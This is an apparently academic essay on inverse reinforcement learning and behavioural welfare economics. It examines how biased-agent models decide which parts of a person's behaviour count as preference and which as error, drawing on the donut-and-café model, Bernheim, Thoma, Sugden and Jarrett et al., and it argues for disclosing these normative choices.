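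One of their examples is an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990). Some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, and their median valuation of the mug was $3.12. Other students received the mug as a gift and then said what they would sell it for. Their median price was $7.12. Students in both groups would go home with either a mug or some money, so the difference seems irrational, but we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. A psychologist can explain both prices by saying that people pay more attention to losses than to gains, and calling one of the prices correct adds nothing to that explanation.

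A simple model can nevertheless produce a "correct" price. Suppose that the mug is worth m dollars and that losses count λ times as much as gains. Students who choose will then value the mug at m, and students who sell will ask for λm, so the medians of $3.12 and $7.12 give m = 3.12 and λ = 2.28. If the researcher resets λ to 1 to remove the bias, the mug is worth $3.12 to everyone. Another researcher could fit both medians just as exactly by assuming that people fail to notice some of a mug's attractions until they own one. This researcher would conclude that the choosers noticed only 44 per cent of the mug's value, reset that figure to 100 per cent, and arrive at $7.12.

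Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker made a serious proposal of this kind in 2001. In their example, a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient using the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. The doctor estimates how far the patient overweights losses and distorts probabilities, then replaces both estimates with the values that expected utility theory requires. A researcher who infers k in the 2016 model and then sets it to zero follows the same steps.

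The likeness extends to the other components. In *Nudge* (2008), Thaler and Sunstein describe bad decisions as ones that people would not have made under four ideal conditions. Three of these correspond to components of biased agent models:

| Ideal condition in *Nudge* | Component that departs from it | What the optimal agent has |
|---|---|---|
| Complete information | p(s) | complete and correct beliefs |
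| Complete self-control | k and Y | no discounting |
| Unlimited cognitive ability | planning horizon or search budget, in models of myopia | a plan to the end of the episode |
| Full attention | none of its own | – |

U corresponds to the inner agent's preferences, and p(s), Y, k and α correspond to the shell. The match is imperfect because the optimal agent in the 2016 paper still has softmax noise, which is part of the shell. But a researcher who reports only U as what the person wants also leaves out the noise.

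A modeller could answer that U is only a convenient device for prediction. Infante and colleagues accept this use, and agree that economists often predict well by starting from a model of rational choice and adding a few psychological terms. They would also accept what they call regularisation, in which a doctor tidies up a patient's answers to make them usable, without claiming to have found preferences that the patient had all along. They object when someone presents the result as a correction of the person's own errors, as Evans and colleagues do. Evans and colleagues warn that a model that predicts well may still miss the smoker's values, so they assume that there are values for a better model to find.

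### A perfect reasoner in the cafeteria

A person may have a true preference even if no separate part of the mind contains it. A researcher might define it as whatever the person would choose with perfect reasoning. Infante and colleagues test this definition with a man called Joe, who takes cake or fruit, whichever the cafeteria displays more prominently. They imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings and unlimited knowledge, intelligence and self-control, and ask whether the display would still influence SuperReasoner's choice.

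SuperReasoner knows exactly how much the fruit would help his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. He could work out which is better if there were a rule for weighing health against enjoyment, but perhaps nothing he cares about supplies one. He still feels drawn to whatever is at the front of the counter, and he breaks no rule of sound reasoning if he takes it. Removing every fault from Joe's reasoning may therefore leave his choices as inconsistent as before.

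The 2016 model cannot represent this possibility. Under U, either one food has the higher total or the totals are exactly equal. A tie does not describe Joe either. Charging a few pence extra for one food would break a tie in favour of the other, but Joe would pay a small premium for whichever food is at the front.

The argument is strongest for influences such as the position of a cake, which have no bearing on Joe's life. It is weaker for people who struggle against something they recognise as a problem. Infante and colleagues concede that a model with a far-sighted part and an impulsive part may reasonably represent a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit. The smoker is such a case, but someone who occasionally eats a donut is probably not.

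### Whether the replies need an inner agent

Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics who had defended a limited form of purification, replied that he could identify some of Joe's preferences without imagining an inner rational agent. Suppose that Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman takes these concerns and feelings as evidence that health and appearance matter more to Joe than sweets do.

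Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, answer by adding details to the story. Joe also thinks that small pleasures matter, and that a person can be too strict about past resolutions. He regrets the cake when he looks at his waistline in the mirror. But if he had come to the cafeteria with too little money for cake, he might have regretted having to eat the fruit. To conclude that Joe prefers fruit, Hausman has to give his judgment at the mirror more authority than his judgment in the cafeteria.

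Hausman's reply does not need an inner agent when all the evidence about a person agrees. If Joe regretted the cake both while eating it and at the mirror, that would be good evidence about what he wants. But when his judgments conflict, someone has to decide which one represents him, and calling one the product of correct reasoning assumes that Joe has an ability nobody has observed.

Hausman also denies that getting what one prefers is the same as being well off. He treats preferences as evidence of what is good for a person only when they are self-interested, well informed and free of distortion. On this view, U might be useful evidence of what is good for the woman at lunch even if she never ranks restaurants by their undiscounted totals. But the researcher would then need other evidence that people's lives go better when they choose by those totals.

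Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, starts from a dilemma about hidden preferences. They may be states of mind that a person has while she acts against them, or preferences that she would have under better conditions. Thoma finds the first view implausible for most inconsistent choices, because it would make all of them cases of weakness of will. On the second view, hidden preferences may reveal little about what the person wants now. If she knew everything, she might have no wish to read, but that is no reason to think she doesn't want to read today.

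Both problems arise for the woman one step from the donut shop. At that point, nothing in her current planning ranks the café higher. She has changed her mind and is not acting against her present judgment. A researcher could say she would choose the café if she did not discount, but would then have to explain why that imaginary choice expresses her view.

Thoma's solution is to appeal to the desires that underlie preferences and that people combine when they choose, such as desires for taste, health or low cost. A person who misjudges which option best serves these desires makes a mistake by her own standards. The utilities in the 2016 model fit this account quite well. We can read the donut's +10 and −6 as how much the woman likes eating it and how much she dislikes feeling ill, and she can have these likes and dislikes without an inner agent.

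The undiscounted totals are harder to justify, because the woman does not combine her likes and dislikes that way when she chooses. If someone's choices vary with the circumstances and no misunderstanding explains why, Thoma would treat each choice as a permissible way of combining that person's desires, and conclude that there may be no fact about which option is better for them. A researcher who prefers the undiscounted totals has to assume an ideal way of combining desires that the woman does not use, which reintroduces the inner rational agent.

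### Correcting only facts and logic

*In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim, 2021) defends a method that corrects much less. The method separates judgments about what to aim for from judgments about how to get it, and allows a researcher to correct only judgments about how to get it. In one of Bernheim's examples, Norma has heard that a yellow box contains pears and a red box apples. She misremembers, picks the yellow box because she expects bananas, and would have picked the red one if she had looked inside. We can conclude that the red box is better for her without assuming an inner agent. The same reasoning applies to the woman who walks to the closed noodle shop.

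It does not cover discounting. Bernheim argues that a person who shows weakness of will is still expressing preferences, and that critics who call her choice a mistake are disputing her aims. By this standard, k is part of what the woman at lunch wants. Naivety is different because it involves a false forecast. Bernheim imagines giving a naive person a machine that reproduces all her future choices, so that she can decide today knowing what she will do later. With the machine, the woman at lunch would plan as a sophisticated agent does and take the detour.

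At the door of the donut shop, she is not mistaken about the facts, so the machine would not change her mind. The method would therefore leave her two rankings unreconciled, as Bernheim and Rangel's criterion does. Bernheim's defence succeeds without an inner agent, but it supports only part of the division in the 2016 model, because it treats false beliefs and naivety as errors but not discounting.

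In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden doubts that facts and aims can always be separated so neatly. Bernheim had worked on an experiment in which people valued the same investment under two descriptions. For example, one description might promise 5 per cent a year on $100 for 14 years, and the other a payment of $198 after 14 years. Someone who does not understand compound interest may value the two differently. Bernheim and his co-authors treat her valuation of the $198 as correct.

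Sugden replies that a rate of return and a final payment are two ways of stating the same facts, and that neither is more correct. An ordinary person does not calculate the cash she will receive and then discount it, so the researcher may be correcting a factual belief that the person never had.

Bernheim suggests a test that would partly answer this. Someone who sees only the interest rate may pay to learn the final payment, while someone who sees the final payment may pay nothing to learn the rate. If people behaved this way, their own choices would show which description they find more useful. The test has no obvious equivalent for discounting, because the woman at the donut shop already knows when each pleasure will arrive.

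### Endorsement on reflection

Perhaps a deviation is an error if the person herself would disown it on reflection. Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, contrasts an addict who wishes that his craving did not move him with another who is content to have it. Because both take the drug, the 2016 model could give them the same utilities and the same k, but asking them would reveal the difference. By this standard, the researcher is right to treat the unwilling smoker's discounting as an error but would be wrong to treat the contented smoker's discounting as one.

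Savage reported a well-known case of reflection about his own choices. He considered two pairs of gambles devised by the economist Maurice Allais:

| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | $500,000 for certain | 10% chance of $2,500,000, 89% chance of $500,000, 1% chance of nothing |
| Pair 2 | 11% chance of $500,000 | 10% chance of $2,500,000 |

Savage at first preferred the safer option in pair 1 and the riskier option in pair 2, which violates the axioms of his own theory of choice. He then imagined settling each gamble by drawing one of 100 numbered tickets. Within each pair, 89 of the tickets pay the same whichever option he takes, so only the other 11 matter. For those 11, both pairs offer a choice between $500,000 and a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. He preferred the $500,000, so he changed his choice in pair 2 and felt he had corrected an error.

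This is a good example of someone improving his choices by his own standards. But Infante and colleagues point out that Savage settled the conflict by consulting his feelings about a third choice, and that nothing shows this is the only right way to do it. Someone who does not accept Savage's axioms might reflect just as carefully and keep both original answers. Even if everyone ended up with consistent preferences, this would not show that they had them before they reflected.

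Reflection can also change with a person's condition. Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered workers a free snack to be delivered a week later. For the same delivery time, workers were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, than if they chose just after lunch. This complicates the long-run criterion, which relies on choices made in advance, because the workers' appetite when choosing affected what they picked for the following week.

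Infante and colleagues expect that if Joe were asked which of his moods best represents his true self, his answer would also depend on his mood. Sugden suspects that people's basic sense of what matters to them depends on mood too, in which case the underlying desires Thoma describes would be no more stable than the preferences based on them.

Taking a majority of a person's judgments does not solve the problem, because the result can depend on when a researcher asks. Suppose a smoker endorses quitting when asked in the morning and rejects it when asked in the evening. Nine morning interviews and one evening interview will give a 90 per cent majority for quitting, and the reverse schedule will give the same majority against it. If she endorses quitting at both times, even with a cigarette in her hand, the researcher has a strong reason to treat her smoking as an error. If her answers conflict,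 the researcher can accurately report only that she has no settled view.

### Doing better than the person

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano (2015) explains why a builder of AI systems cannot avoid the question just by modelling people as accurately as possible and labelling nothing as error. He supposes that a researcher has unlimited computing power and complete information about what a person would do. A system that used a perfect model of her to choose its actions would do exactly what she would do, including buying the cigarettes. To do better, it needs a model of her mistakes, which specifies which parts of her behaviour to drop. Christiano therefore regards the model of error as the main part of the problem.

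His argument gives a builder who wants to improve on human decisions a reason to draw the line somewhere, but no reason to think the 2016 model draws it correctly. A system can also be useful without improving on anyone's decisions, for instance by carrying them out faster. Even an assistant that only tells the woman the noodle shop has closed assumes something about her errors, though few people would object to that assumption.

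Sugden would judge policies by the opportunities they give people, whatever people then choose. By this criterion, a policy that adds an option and removes none is an improvement, and nobody has to decide whether choosing a donut was a mistake. But people sometimes want fewer options, like the rickshaw drivers who gave up money for an incentive to stay sober. Sugden's approach can count the chance to accept a restriction as an opportunity. But once the restriction is in force and a driver wants a drink, someone still has to decide whether to let him out of it.

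In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and Ashton (2024) question whether AI systems should aim to satisfy preferences at all. They argue that a ranking of options leaves out much of what people mean by their values, and that representing values with a utility function ignores the possibility that some have no common measure. SuperReasoner's difficulty with health and enjoyment would be an example. They also deny that a rational agent has to maximise expected utility, and point out that expected utility theory doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable. They propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on.

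An assistant for the smoker might then buy cigarettes when she asks for them, remind her of her plan to quit if she has requested reminders, and never hide anything without her consent. People could agree on these rules without deciding whether her discounting is an error. They would find it harder to agree on what it should do if she tells it in the morning to refuse any cigarette order and then places one that evening.

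## How visible the normative choices are and how they can be stated

People need to know what an assistant's designers already count as error before they can agree on what the assistant may correct. A reader of the 2016 paper can find most of these choices, although one appears only in the equations and the paper gives reasons for few of them.

### What a reader of the 2016 paper can find

| Choice | Where it appears | Reason given |
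|---|---|---|
| False beliefs and time inconsistency are deviations | a heading, "Deviations from optimality" | people show both, and some regret the result |
| The optimal agent gives later rewards full weight | the label on its definition | none |
| Softmax noise is not a deviation | a remark that every agent in the paper has it | none |
| No agent discounts at a steady rate | the discounting equation and the list of types | none |
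| Every value within a range is equally likely beforehand | one sentence about the priors | none, but one check on the prior for noise |
| Undiscounted utility is what the person prefers | scattered phrases | human observers interpret the same walks in a similar way |

The abstract of Evans and colleagues' paper describes false beliefs and inconsistent choices as departures from optimality. It does not mention that the paper's standard of optimality also rules out discounting at a steady rate, and the full text is easy to misread on this point. They introduce the optimal agent as one with "no time inconsistency", then label its definition "full knowledge, no discounting". Someone who discounts at a steady rate is time-consistent, so they fit the first description but not the second.

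In a footnote, Evans and colleagues add that this is the agent in the standard setup of a Markov decision process. But researchers often include a discount rate in that setup, as Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) do in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, so convention is no reason to leave one out. Evans and colleagues also note in their slides that any non-exponential discounting implies time inconsistency, so they knew that exponential discounting was different.

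The priors depend on which quantity the researcher chooses, although they look neutral because they make every value of that quantity equally likely. Suppose k can be anything from 0 to 2. If all values of k are equally likely, there is a 50 per cent chance that k is above 1, in which case a reward one step away counts for less than half its full value. If the researcher instead made all values of that reward's weight, from 1/3 to 1, equally likely, the chance of it counting for less than half would be 25 per cent.

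Evans and colleagues argue that Alice's path is suboptimal whichever restaurant she prefers, because she ends up at the farther of two identical donut shops. The argument is good, since even an agent who discounts the future at a constant rate would have gone to the nearer shop. It shows that something went wrong, but not that she wants the café. That conclusion depends on reading the undiscounted totals as her preferences, and Evans and colleagues never justify that reading.

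In their conclusion, they acknowledge that anyone who builds a system to learn preferences must make assumptions about how preferences relate to behaviour. They then criticise the assumption that people plan optimally, but don't discuss the assumption that U alone is the preference.

### Helping people overcome biases

The judgement is plainer in the slides, where Evans and colleagues use "errors" first for random noise and then for "systematic errors" such as the smoker's. In statistics, an error is the part of the data a model leaves unexplained, but by the time the word is applied to the smoker, it means a mistake.

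They set out a three-step plan: build flexible models of biased agents, infer biases and preferences together, and, if this works, help people "overcome biases". The plan has no step for finding out which of the inferred biases a person would like to overcome.

That step would matter in one of their examples. John is choosing between a tall mountain and a short one, and he knows that the tall one has the better view but a small risk of death or injury. In their model, he may imagine only a few climbs before deciding. If the risk is 1 per cent and he imagines ten climbs, there is a 90 per cent chance that all of them end safely, so he may choose the tall mountain even if he doesn't value the view very highly. They call this "neglect of low-probability events". But John may have thought about the danger and accepted it. An assistant that corrected for neglect would then keep him from climbing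 a mountain he wanted to climb.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

Some later researchers state the division more openly. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) study language models that play games about shared resources. They divide their model's parameters into preferences, such as concern for a partner's payoff or the environment, and "behavioral mechanisms", which include discounting, looking only one step ahead, repeating the last action and choosing at random. Their discount factor is constant, so they classify even consistent impatience as a behavioral mechanism rather than a preference.

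They also state that their priors favour utility-maximising behaviour. For example, the prior probability of a discount factor below one half is only about 6 per cent. This choice affects what they count as preference. If an agent contributes little to a common fund, it may care little about its partner or may discount the later benefits. When the data fit both explanations equally well, the prior favours the one that relies less on discounting, so the model will tend to infer that the agent is selfish.

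Abels and colleagues told the language models what to value, so they could check the inferred preferences against the instructed ones, which is impossible with people. In the three games, the correlation between the two was between 0.87 and 0.92. But when they told agents to care only about the environment, the average inferred weight on the environment was 0.985 in one game and 0.423 in another. The agents may have followed the instruction less closely in the second game, or the method may have inferred their preferences incorrectly.

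Banerjee and colleagues instead assume that they know the reward and infer only the biases. In a simple simulation, a driver gains 100 for reaching the goal, loses 100 for hitting a parked car and may slip on ice. Paying attention to an object reduces the driver's reward by 1, so ignoring some objects can be sensible. Only a further tendency to notice or ignore a kind of object counts as a bias. They list as limitations that they took the reward as known, chose the possible biases in advance and tested the method only on synthetic behaviour.

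This is good disclosure, but their "bias" also covers some useful habits. In one of their examples, a person who has driven a lot in North Dakota has learned to look out for ice, a habit few passengers would want to correct.

In research on dual-system choice and recommender systems, the classification is often part of a definition. In the 2026 model from *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, for example, System 2 controls a choice with a fixed probability and always takes the best option, while System 1 picks each option with probability proportional to its appeal. Suppose System 2 prefers the café and is in control 30 per cent of the time, and the donut appeals to System 1 three times as much as the café. The person will choose the donut 0.7 × 0.75 = 52.5 per cent of the time, and all of those choices will count as "biased".

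*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) also models a user with two systems, but its "fully rational" System 2 discounts future rewards at a steady rate. Rationality in this model therefore includes the impatience that the 2016 standard removes. Each definition is clear, but a reader who knows only one of the models could easily miss that the definitions differ.

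*Hybrid Personalization Using Declarative and Procedural Memory Modules of the Cognitive Architecture* (2025) proposes a recommender with rules that counteract biases. One rule could reduce conformity by giving more weight to content unlike what the user usually prefers. If someone watches popular programmes so that she can discuss them with friends, this rule would correct a preference she would defend. The paper lists the biases the recommender would counteract, and describes research on making such biases transparent as being at an early stage.

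*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) directly addresses whether a recommender should serve what users choose or what makes them better off. It measures regret by how much worse the chosen option turned out than one the user passed up, so the recommender's designer still has to decide what "worse" means.

### Separating what is fixed from what is learned

Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, build the researcher's choices into the mathematics. They describe a planner that turns a list of parameters, θ, into behaviour, and they divide the list in two:

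θ = (θ_norm, θ_desc)

The researcher fixes the normative parameters, θ_norm, in advance and infers only the descriptive ones, θ_desc, from behaviour. Ordinary IRL is the special case in which θ_desc contains only the utility function. The notation makes clear that ordinary IRL also fixes everything else about the person, usually at the values for a perfectly rational agent.

Jarrett and colleagues accept that nobody can infer anything useful from behaviour without such restrictions. They call theirs "active specifications" to distinguish them from passive assumptions. They claim only that a doctor behaves as if the inferred parameters were true of her, not that the parameters describe her thinking.

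Their first example is a simulated doctor who must decide whether a patient is ill. Half of all patients are ill, and each test is right 70 per cent of the time. Each test lowers her payoff by 1, a correct diagnosis raises it by 10 and a wrong one lowers it by 36. After two positive tests, the probability of illness is 0.84. For a doctor who knows these figures, diagnosing illness at that point is worth 2.9, while ordering another test is worth 3.2, so she should test again.

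Jarrett and colleagues simulated two doctors who tend to make the diagnosis after two positive tests. One overestimates how much the tests reveal. The other interprets them correctly but needs less evidence before deciding. Ordinary IRL explains both by changing the utilities. The specified utilities make a wrong diagnosis 3.6 times as bad as a correct one is good, but IRL infers a ratio of 2.7 for the first doctor and 2.6 for the second. If a correct diagnosis gained 10 and a wrong one lost only 27, stopping after two tests would be the better choice, with an expected utility of 4.3 against 3.9 for testing further. Jarrett and colleagues' method fixes the utilities at the specified values and can tell the two doctors apart.

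They then applied the method to records of 1,737 patients in a study of Alzheimer's disease, where doctors had to decide whether to order a brain scan. They assumed that a scan costs 1 and that becoming more than 90 per cent certain of the patient's condition is worth 2.5. On their measure of optimism, where 0 is neutral, doctors scored about 0.26 over all patients. The scores were much closer to neutral for groups at higher risk:

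| Patients | Optimism |
|---|---|
| All | 0.26 |
| With the ApoE4 genetic risk factor | 0.0017 |
| Women | 0.0011 |
| Over 75 | 0.0004 |

Jarrett and colleagues point out that this pattern agrees with medical knowledge about who is at risk. The pattern also depends on the values they fixed. Doctors may think that certainty matters more for a patient of 50, who has to plan her working life, than for one of 80. The model uses the same value of certainty for both patients, so any resulting difference in scans would have to appear as a difference in the doctors' beliefs or decision-making.

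The method therefore makes it easy to see which values the researchers imposed, but it does not justify them. Its division between fixed and inferred parts also differs from the division between preference and error. In the medical example, the utility function is fixed, so a doctor who departs from it may only disagree with the researchers about what matters. In the 2016 model, all five components would belong to θ_desc because Evans and colleagues infer them all. They decide to keep U and discard k after the inference, and this notation does not record that decision.

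### Reporting more than one result

A researcher can state the normative choice by reporting what the same fitted model implies when different components count as error. O'Donoghue and Rabin give economists similar advice about welfare standards.

The earlier exercise example (β = 0.5, an effort of 6 and a later benefit of 8) shows how much can depend on this. Suppose that the woman's city pays her 2.5 on the spot for each visit to a gym. Exercising is now worth 0.5 × 8 − 6 + 2.5 = 0.5 to her, so she goes. The payment is a gain to her and an equal loss to taxpayers, which leaves the exercise itself:

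| How present bias counts | Value of one visit | Value of 50 visits |
|---|---|---|
| As error | 8 − 6 = +2 | +100 |
| As preference | 4 − 6 = −2 | −100 |

An economist who reported only the first row would recommend the scheme, and a reader could not tell that the recommendation depended on treating the agent's present bias as a mistake.

Evans and colleagues compare models of the three lunches with and without time inconsistency. Their comparison shows what happens when a researcher leaves discounting out of the explanation of a person's behaviour, but not what the model with discounting would imply if her discounting were part of what she wants.

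Reporting several results has limits. If discounting, naivety, false beliefs and noise can each count as either error or preference, there are 16 possible reports, and someone has to choose which to print. An assistant deciding whether to order a donut can act on only one of them. All 16 also leave out any influence that the modeller did not include, such as habit.

### Asking the person

*Recommended Selves* (2026) argues that behaviour cannot reveal whether users want to have the preferences they act on. It quotes an example of someone who clicks on celebrity gossip but would rather not be the sort of person who does, and concludes that a recommender could hardly respect such wishes without asking about them. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) says that clicks and views mostly reflect quick reactions, which is another reason to ask.

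*You Know What You Will Like* (2026) finds that people predict how they will rate items better than recommender systems do. But a good prediction of how much someone will enjoy a donut does not settle whether she should eat it, since she may rate it highly and still wish she had gone to the café.

Most people also cannot give some of the answers. In their slides, Evans and colleagues note that people often act on preferences they could not report as numbers. The woman at lunch could probably tell an assistant to keep her away from donuts, but she probably could not say how much weight she gives to feeling ill one step later.

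When answers and behaviour conflict, a researcher still has to choose between them. Abels and colleagues found such a conflict in language models. In one-off choices designed to measure preferences, the models gave a partner's payoff about as much weight as their own, but in the games they gave it almost none. Although this isn't evidence about people, it shows that adding a second source of information can leave a researcher with two sets of preferences and no rule for choosing between them.

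### A disclosure for the donut and café model

For the woman at lunch, a researcher could disclose the choices in a few lines:

The result is that she prefers the café to the donut, by 10 to 4. In the fit, k = 1, the donut is worth +10 on arrival and −6 one step later, and the café is worth +2 and then +8. The fit assumes that each restaurant has the same utilities at every lunch, that she knows the facts, and that she has no steady discount rate. If she is steadily impatient, the fitted values are wrong. The modeller counts all of her discounting as error on the grounds that a pleasure or pain matters equally whenever it comes, but her behaviour does not require this choice, and the same fit allows others. If the error is breaking the plan she set out with, she should go to the café, which she valued at 1.29 against 1.00 for the donut. If the error is failing to foresee her own choices,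 she should take the detour at the start (1.14 against 1.00), but a donut chosen at the shop is no mistake. If nothing counts as error, she wants the café at the start and the donut one step from the shop, and has no overall ranking. An assistant that relies on the modeller's 10 to 4 result will steer her away from the donut even when she asks for it at the shop door.
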